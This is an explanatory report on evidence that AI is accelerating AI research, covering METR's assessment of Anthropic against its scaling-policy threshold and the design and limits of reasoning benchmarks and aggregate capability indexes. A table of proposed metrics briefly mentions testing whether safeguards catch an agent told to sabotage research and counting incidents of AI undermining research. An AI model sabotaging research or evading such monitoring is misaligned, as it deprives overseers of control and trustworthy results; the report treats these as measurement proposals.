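Staff at Anthropic gave far higher answers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, with the company's best internal model, they considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

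Records of code don't rely on memory, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone, if each line is as good and as concise as before (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

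The result depends on how much extra code increases research output. Eight times as much code is three doublings. If each doubling raises research output by 26%, three doublings multiply it by two. If each raises it by only 10%, the total gain is 33%. And if agents use twice as many lines to do the same job, only two doublings count, and at 26% each they multiply output by about 1.6.

### Anthropic's threshold

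Weak evidence of uplift matters more when a safety policy depends on it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions for the threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. It must also be plausible that the cause is the automation of AI R&D, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that by the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development.

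The threshold concerns how fast models improve, but much of the evidence has concerned people's productivity. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low. In its May review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do R&D in key domains. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration well before full automation.

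In its August risk report, Anthropic again said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. In September it published an R&D Automation Index, which reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The index is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It doesn't measure pace, so 26% is compatible with a large acceleration or a small one. If Claude mostly leads routine projects while people lead the ones that limit overall progress, the pace may hardly change.

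Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was. OpenAI's table gives a reason to doubt this, since success rates ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the task.

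### METR's examination of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, internal analyses and about 15 staff interviews. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number, and compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025.

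It rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's recent estimates had been lower, at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 and then 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

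METR's best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, for example, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI helping people, and that AI had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

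The factor of two may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in models' usefulness. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 1.3 times what METR measured for that period, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The choice of baseline matters for the threshold because the policy compares the present rate with the fastest sustained rate in the past, not the average rate.

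Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in comments reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. METR's estimate is still better evidence than a company's own, since METR saw the redacted material and drew its own conclusions, but all the underlying data came from Anthropic.

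On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this claim on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its existing models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. These positions are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected progress as well as progress it has already seen.

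OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year for the best models from all companies since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, in a period when its use of agents grew many times over and their success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled. Nobody could have predicted a figure like 17% from the growth in use. Epoch AI's estimate covers other companies and some of the same months, when agents were already helping, so the comparison isn't a clean before-and-after test.

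### Two readings of the same records

OpenAI thinks its records fit a common impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", though it expects overall progress to lag behind the individual measures. Naam is more sceptical, estimating that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

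Naam's figure is easy to reconcile with OpenAI's. OpenAI's success rate falls from 46% to 35% when the length of a task doubles. A logistic curve like the one METR fits to its time horizons, drawn through the middle of the two task-length ranges, reaches 80% success for tasks of about a quarter of an hour. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which success rate matters. As with METR's horizons, that depends on whether somebody checks the results.

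Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. This is a serious problem for using those forecasts to predict work inside a laboratory. But a change in what researchers delegate could explain some of the slow growth. If they gave agents vaguer tasks as the models improved, the horizon would grow slowly even if ability grew fast.

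Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute only partly addresses this explanation, because money also pays for staff, data and smaller experiments. METR saw evidence on some of these, but most of it is redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from AI.

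Researchers can also look for acceleration in public results, which aren't redacted. In an August METR research note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for faster rates of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. In another note, Parker Whitfill and Cunningham discuss a model of whether AI's help with AI R&D could produce self-sustaining acceleration. A doubled pace doesn't settle that question, because if each improvement takes more research than the last, better agents may only keep the pace doubled. For the pace to keep rising, their help has to grow faster than the difficulty.

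### Measures that companies could add

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI R&D, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Source of data | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | scores on AI R&D tasks; people, agents and mixed teams on the same tasks; whether safeguards catch an agent told to sabotage research; how readily models misbehave; the compute needed to reach a fixed score |
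| Surveys | researchers' use of AI and their estimated productivity gains; the role of AI in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily work | how researchers spend their time; defects in work produced by AI; incidents in which AI systems undermined research |
| Company totals | the number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute among activities; compute as a share of R&D spending; which actions AI systems may take without approval |

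Several of these would fill gaps in the current records. Tracking researchers' time would show how much of it they spend checking and correcting agents, which a success rate doesn't measure. Trials with mixed teams would measure uplift in realistic working conditions, although Chan and colleagues warn that recruiting skilled participants is expensive and that results from different groups are hard to compare over time. The compute needed to reach a fixed score measures one part of progress more directly than an index does, and it doesn't depend on what staff believe about their productivity. If a company needs half as much compute this year as last year to reach the same score, its methods have become twice as efficient.

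None of the metrics is reliable alone. For example, compute's share of a company's spending can rise because agents are replacing staff or because GPUs have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining the metrics. They also want companies to compare safety research with capabilities research, since AI might speed up one more than the other.

For the most sensitive metrics, including how companies divide their compute, they suggest that governments collect the figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. This would partly meet Anthropic's objection to disclosure. But so few companies train frontier models that a total would hide little. If there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

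## What reasoning tests ask, and what "human-level" means on them

Outsiders can't see most of what METR saw at Anthropic, so they usually judge a new model by its published test scores. Many of the best-known scores come from reasoning tests, which are sets of hard problems with definite answers. Companies and journalists often compare a model's score with a human score, but the humans may be members of the public, specialists in one field or teams of mathematicians.

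### Puzzles and games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the researcher François Chollet, makes the ARC-AGI tests. They require very little prior knowledge, because the foundation wants to measure how well people and models deal with problems they haven't seen before.

An ARC-AGI-2 task starts with a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. If the rectangle with two holes is red, every other shape with two holes has to become red.

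ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise contains only instructions for replying. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols, so the player has to learn how to get around and fight, and how the patrols move.

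A level's score is (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>, where *a* is the number of actions the player took and *h* is the human baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and taking ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a five-level game the last counts five times as much as the first. A model that completes only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as the baseline on each, scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 10%. If it completed all five at that rate, it would score 25%, so the score is not the share of levels solved.

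### Questions with one right answer

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. An invented example, easier than most real ones, is to estimate the energy width of a particle that lives for 5 × 10<sup>−24</sup> seconds, choosing among 1.3, 13, 130 and 1,300 MeV. The solver has to know that the width is about the reduced Planck constant, ħ, divided by the lifetime, which gives roughly 130 MeV.

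*Humanity's Last Exam* covers far more subjects, and most of its questions require the test-taker to write a short exact answer. One published question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. The hardest, in Tier 4, are close to research. One published problem is to construct a polynomial of degree 19 that meets several conditions and submit its value at 19. The answer is a 25-digit number, which a program can check and nobody could guess. The number alone earns full marks, whereas in a paper a mathematician would also have to prove that the polynomial meets the conditions.

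### The highest scores

*How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) collects the December 2025 scores below from the companies' own announcements. The September 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |
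| GPQA Diamond | 93.8% | Gemini 3 Deep Think | December 2025 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 41.0% | Gemini 3 Deep Think | December 2025 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 40.3% | GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (corrected set) | 98% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |

Much stronger models have come out since December 2025, so the scores from that month are only lower limits on what models can do now. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is harder to place because OpenAI's launch graphs, as listed in Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, include none of the tests in this table. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second to Claude Fable 5.2 on HLE-Diamond, whose name suggests a selection from *Humanity's Last Exam*. OpenAI would have had little reason to include ARC-AGI-3, since the model's predecessor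 scored 99.9% and left almost no room to improve.

By these figures, ARC-AGI-3 and Tier 4 of FrontierMath are both saturated, although GPT-6 Astra scored only 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the foundation's standard harness. A test can also saturate well below 100%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) judges saturation by how close the top systems' scores are to each other, and cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. GPQA Diamond was close to saturation in December 2025, when Gemini 3 Deep Think led GPT-5.2 Pro by 0.6 percentage points, or about one question out of 198. On a test of that length, a score of 93% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance alone. *Humanity's Last Exam* and the lower tiers of FrontierMath still had plenty of room for higher scores then.

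### Which humans, and how many of them

To calibrate ARC-AGI-2, the foundation paid 407 members of the public $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They succeeded in 62% of attempts across all the candidate tasks. On the tasks in the final test, they succeeded in 66% of attempts, or 75% if every task counts equally. But at least two people solved each of these tasks, so the foundation can also say that people can solve 100% of the test.

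The figure is 100% because the foundation dropped every task that fewer than two people had solved. Suppose ten people try every task and each person has a 30% chance of solving it. About 85% of the tasks will have at least two solvers, and the designers will drop the rest. The panel will then have solved the whole test, although its average member solved only 34% of it. A fair comparison with such a panel would give a model ten attempts at each task and count its successes in the same way.

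On the earlier ARC-AGI-1, a preview of OpenAI's o3 did better than the average person but much worse than two good puzzle-solvers. It scored 76% in late 2024, using about $200 of computing per task. According to *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people's performance on that test, the average person solved 47.8% of the evaluation tasks on the first try and 64.2% within three tries. The two puzzle-solvers, whom the test's makers had asked to check the hidden tasks, scored 97% and 98%. o3 also fell short of the 98.8% of evaluation tasks that at least one person in the *H-ARC* study solved. The study and the o3 run used different sets of tasks, but the public tasks in the study were probably easier, so that difference is unlikely to explain o3's lead over the average person.

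For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had ten people try each game and kept the game if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions, counting only the people who completed it. If four of the ten complete a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 80 actions, the foundation takes the third-best of the four, so the baseline is 40. If the other six count as zero, the ten people average less than 40% on that level, even with the small bonus for beating the baseline. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore well above what an average member of the public would get on a hard game.

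GPT-6 Astra easily beat this baseline when it could use OpenAI's own method for managing its notes. ARC Prize reports that in one such run it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But ARC Prize paid people for each game they solved, not for using fewer actions, and a model's score doesn't depend on how fast it is or how much it thinks. The model also cost much more than people did. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 per attempted game for people, before bonuses.

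GPQA tested experts on questions written by other specialists in their field. The experts, who had or were working towards a doctorate in that field, got 65% right on the full set of 448 questions. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The Diamond set contains only questions that experts could answer and most non-experts couldn't, so experts do better on it partly because of how the questions were selected. The expert score also combines people from different fields. A chemist who sat the whole test would be an expert on only some of the questions.

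Epoch AI held a competition in 2025 to get a human score for FrontierMath. About 40 mathematics students and specialists worked in eight teams for four and a half hours. The average team solved about 19% of the problems. The teams combined solved about 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined. The teams would surely have done better with a week to work.

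*Humanity's Last Exam* doesn't report a human score for the whole test. It excludes questions that leading models of the time could answer, so the first published scores were bound to be low.

Models may also have had practice that the people didn't. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model received grids of numbers but described them in colours, matching numbers to colours as the ARC-AGI tests do. The prompt didn't mention this scheme. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model's training data included many ARC-AGI tasks. A developer can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the correct solutions. A high score after that much practice is weaker evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar problem. To make practice less useful, the foundation gave the private ARC-AGI-3 games different mechanics from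 the public ones.

### What it takes for a test to be valid

A model can beat every human baseline on a test that doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to, into parts that evaluators can check separately.

Content validity means that the test covers every important part of the ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use convenient numbers, so we can't tell from a good score whether a model can do arithmetic with larger numbers. Ecological validity means that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the ability. Predictive validity means that we can predict later performance from the scores. A research test with predictive validity would give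 higher scores to models that go on to do better research.

Convergent validity means that scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means that they don't depend on unrelated abilities. ARC-AGI-1 had weak discriminant validity. In its 2020 competition, the entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible programs until one fitted the examples. Such a score reflects computing power more than abstract reasoning. The foundation designed ARC-AGI-2 to make this method much less effective. It also found no clear relationship between people's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background, which is some evidence that the test doesn't depend on specialist knowledge, at least in people.

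The foundation wants ARC-AGI-3 to test reasoning, not perception, but whether it does is disputed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) is subtitled "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". If that's right, a low score may only mean that a model has trouble seeing shapes in a grid of numbers. The foundation's counterevidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, although the game sent its frames in the same format both times. But the Duke harness let the model run its own code on earlier frames, which could have helped it read the grid as well as plan.

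Test-makers often leave such questions open. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences. 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a one-point lead was due to chance. About a third compared models with people, and just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

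These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it can't show whether newer tests such as *Humanity's Last Exam* and ARC-AGI-3 are better.

### Defining an ability by its relations to others

Evaluators need to know what reasoning is before they can check whether a test measures it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts from psychology of what makes a test valid. Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that an ability gets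 its meaning from a network of relations to other abilities and to observable results.

Freiesleben prefers the network. Borsboom's condition is very hard to meet because nobody has found a component inside a language model that corresponds to reasoning in general. Messick and Kane's approach helps people judge conclusions but does little to define reasoning. A network defines reasoning in a way that evaluators can check.

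An evaluator would first write down what reasoning consists of, such as continuing sequences, solving logic problems and planning several steps ahead, and how it should relate to other abilities. In this network, reasoning should go together with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The evaluator would then build a test for each of these abilities and run many models on all the tests. If reasoning scores rise with working-memory scores and are unrelated to emotional-intelligence scores, the reasoning test has passed. Otherwise, either the test or the network is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because methods for validating AI benchmarks are still immature.

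Borsboom objects that correlations, however strong, can't prove that a test measures an ability. Freiesleben replies that if an ability causes the scores, it should also produce the expected correlations, so checking them is at least necessary. Another problem is that the best-developed networks describe people. In people, good reasoning usually comes with good working memory, but Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that a model can be strong in one and weak in the other. An evaluator who changed the network every time a result didn't fit could end up with a definition that no result could contradict.

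For research ability, the network might include the predictions that models with more of it get better grades in shadow evaluations and choose more promising experiments, and that it depends only slightly on remembering obscure facts. A reasoning test would be a good measure of research ability if its scores followed the same pattern. There is too little data to check this yet. Freiesleben points out that one advantage of testing models rather than people is that it's easy to run the same models through more benchmarks. But shadow evaluations are slow to grade, and Kirgis and colleagues have published results for only two models.

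### What research requires and these tests leave out

Content validity is easier to check, because it only requires comparing the tests with the work. Test-takers don't have to choose a problem, because the test-makers have already decided which questions are worth asking. For GPQA, *Humanity's Last Exam* and FrontierMath, the test-makers also know that each question has an answer. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to an exception, because players have to discover the goal, but that goal is already in the game's code. A research team choosing between four projects that would each take a month has no such goal to discover, and all four may turn out to be a waste of time.

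Test-takers also don't have to decide what would count as an answer, because the test has them pick one of four options, fill in a grid or submit a number. The team studying near-copies in web text had to decide whether a small gap in the loss meant anything and which further experiment would settle it. The TabPFN agent got this kind of decision wrong when it concluded from a few failures that no alarm could work. Zvi describes a related weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he thinks can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

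Budgets matter only a little in these tests. In ARC-AGI-3, a model loses credit for wasted moves, and the foundation stops it once it has taken five times the human median number of moves on a level. But thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, so the model never has to choose between thinking, experimenting and checking its results. GPT-5.6 Sol had to make that choice in the TabPFN project, and it spent most of its money on testing hypotheses.

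Giving up on a failed approach is also much easier in a test. A player in ARC-AGI-3 sees the effect of every move immediately and can undo it or restart the level. Someone working on a FrontierMath problem can drop a line of argument after a few minutes. In research, the evidence that an approach has failed may be weak and arrive late, after the researcher has spent most of the budget on it. The agents in the shadow evaluations never started over, despite repeated rejections.

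### In defence of the tests

The designers of reasoning tests rarely say that their tests measure research ability. *Humanity's Last Exam* limits its claim to closed-ended academic questions. Others have made larger claims. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people might look back on it as the model with which artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. ARC Prize, whose test had supplied one of the model's most striking scores, wrote that saturating ARC-AGI-3 wasn't proof of AGI. It pointed out that the test's games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and said it was looking into how to test open-ended innovation.

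A narrow test can also help explain a failure. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators still disagree about why their agents failed, because a research project requires all the relevant skills at once. ARC-AGI-3 mostly requires a player to form a theory about an unfamiliar system, test it with little effort and use it to plan. GPT-6 Astra did this very well. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation, and when it could run code, it wrote a program for the maze game that compared its predictions with what happened. If Astra failed at a research project, its developers would have good reason to look for a cause other than a general inability to form and test hypotheses.

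The ARC-AGI series also has some claim to predictive validity. Models trained only to continue text did badly on ARC-AGI-1 regardless of size, and scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. Such reasoning models later made coding agents much more useful, so the foundation credits its tests with detecting an important change early. This is a single case described after the fact, but many other benchmarks had been rising steadily and did not show the change.

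A model can be useful in research even if it scores very low on tests of these skills. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, at 0.50%. At about the same time, it led both PostTrainBench and MLS-Bench, where agents train models and try to improve on published methods. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Opus 4.6 had no tools on ARC-AGI-3 and could write and run code on the other two. But AI researchers normally give their agents those tools, so the 0.50% would have been a poor guide to how much engineering work the model could take over.

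## How many test results become one number

A single test can be a poor guide to a model's capability, so evaluators often combine each model's results on many tests into one aggregate score. The company Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tests and takes a weighted average. Epoch AI collects whatever results exist and fits a statistical model to them.

### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, current in November 2026. The index has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25% of the score.

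| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | parts of long business projects |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | office workflows across several simulated apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | changes to open-source software |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | technical jobs at the command line |
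| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | research workflows in five sciences |
| | CritPt, hard subset | 10% | physics problems with checkable answers |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | factual questions, with a penalty for made-up answers |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 refined questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* |

The index is the sum of each score times its weight, so ten more points on HLE-Diamond add 1 point to the index and ten more on AA-Briefcase add 1.5.

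Every result must first be on a scale from 0 to 100. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as in chess, largely from judges' comparisons of pairs of models. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. Dividing by 1,000 would double the effect of every rating point. A test's influence therefore depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on its weight. If the leading models all score between 50 and 52 on a test with a weight of 15%, it can separate them by only 0.3 index points, while a test with a weight of 5% can separate them by 2 points if their scores range from 20 to 60.

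### One ability per model, one difficulty per test

A weighted average is fair only if every model takes every test, and most collections of results have large gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Its method, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models that education researchers developed to compare students who took different exams.

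Each model *m* has one ability, *C*<sub>m</sub>. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, *D*<sub>b</sub>, and a slope, α<sub>b</sub>. The expected score is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time horizon. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. The steeper test is better at separating models close to its difficulty, but models far above or below it all score near 100% or 0%.

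In the following invented example, all three tests have a slope of 0.1, and model B never took the third.

| Test | Model A | Model B | A's lead in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 60% | about 6 |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | about 4 |
| 3 | 27% | not taken | unknown |

The plain averages are 50% for both models, even though A did better on both tests they share, because B skipped the hardest one. The formula avoids this mistake. Solving it for ability gives

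*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub> = log(score / (1 − score)) / α<sub>b</sub>

On test 1, A is about 10 points above the test's difficulty and B about 4 above, so A leads by about 6. On test 2, A is exactly at the difficulty and B is about 4 below it, so A leads by about 4. The average lead is 5.

The scale has no natural zero, so we have to fix one value. If we set A's ability at 150, B's is 145. A scored 27% on test 3, so that test's difficulty is about 10 points above A's ability, or 160. B never took test 3, but its expected score on it is σ(0.1 × (145 − 160)), or about 18%.

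Five scores are too few to estimate the slopes in addition to the abilities and difficulties, so the example assumed the slopes. Epoch AI estimates all three together and gives each ability a range of uncertainty. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between values are meaningful. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a value. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

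### What one scale makes possible

With a single ability score for each model, researchers can compare models that never took the same useful test. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older language test. But other models have taken both easier and harder tests, and their results connect the two ends of the scale.

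Combining tests also reduces noise. If each test measures a model's ability with a standard error of 6 points, and the errors are independent, the average of four tests has a standard error of 3 points and the average of sixteen has 1.5. Ho and colleagues found some evidence of this benefit when they used benchmark results to predict METR's time horizons. Their combined ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath alone reached 97%, but only about ten models had both results, and high correlations are easy to get with so few.

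Averaging can't remove an error that affects many tests in the same direction. If a developer trains a model on material resembling the tests, the model's scores and index all rise. Epoch AI accepts that it overestimates some models for this reason, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train this way more than others.

A long series on one scale also lets researchers look for changes in pace, as METR did with Anthropic's version of the index. In simulated data with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the pace hadn't changed, their method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The 38% comes from simulations, so it doesn't apply directly to METR's estimate, but it is a reason not to rely on the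 index alone.

### Equal totals and opposite strengths

One number can't show what a model is good at. Suppose model X averages 60 on coding and science but 40 on knowledge work and general questions, and model Y has the opposite results. If the four areas have equal weight, both models score 50 overall.

| Weight on coding and science | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 54 | 46 |
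| 30% | 46 | 54 |

Both models are the same in every row. A developer that wants help with research engineering has reason to prefer the second row, and an office that wants reports written has reason to prefer the third. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions, with weights that depend on how often each capability comes up in real work. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, multi-step office work makes up 30% of the index for finance and accounting.

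Real models can be just as uneven. Raschka gives the category scores of Mistral Large 4, which has an index of 26.0. It scores 40.6 on knowledge work and 31.7 on general questions, but only 18.9 on coding and 13.0 on science. Its total would be 22.0 if coding and science made up 70% of the weight, and 30.1 if they made up 30%.

The ECI has weights too, but nobody sets them directly. A benchmark has more influence on a model's value if its scores rise steeply with ability near that model's level and contain little noise. A subject has more influence if it has more benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Of the 13 benchmarks in the index that Epoch AI runs itself, four are old and new versions of FrontierMath. Mathematics therefore counts for more in the value of a model that has taken all four than in that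 of a model that has taken only the new ones.

Missing test results also matter. In the worked example, B's expected score on test 3, based only on its other results, is 18%. Suppose B specializes in what test 3 measures and would have scored 45%. A would then trail B by about 8 points on that test, A's average lead would shrink from 5 points to less than 1, and B's ability would be about 149 instead of 145.

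Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value. It also calculates separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, though not for AI research. In an example from its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model has a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155, which means it does as well in mathematics as expected of a model at 160, but worse in other areas.

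### How much one factor explains

Models that do well in mathematics are usually better than average at other things too, which supports the single-ability assumption. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and only a little lower, 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

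Ho and colleagues checked how well their formula fitted the actual scores. It explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% with a cut-off of 25 scores.

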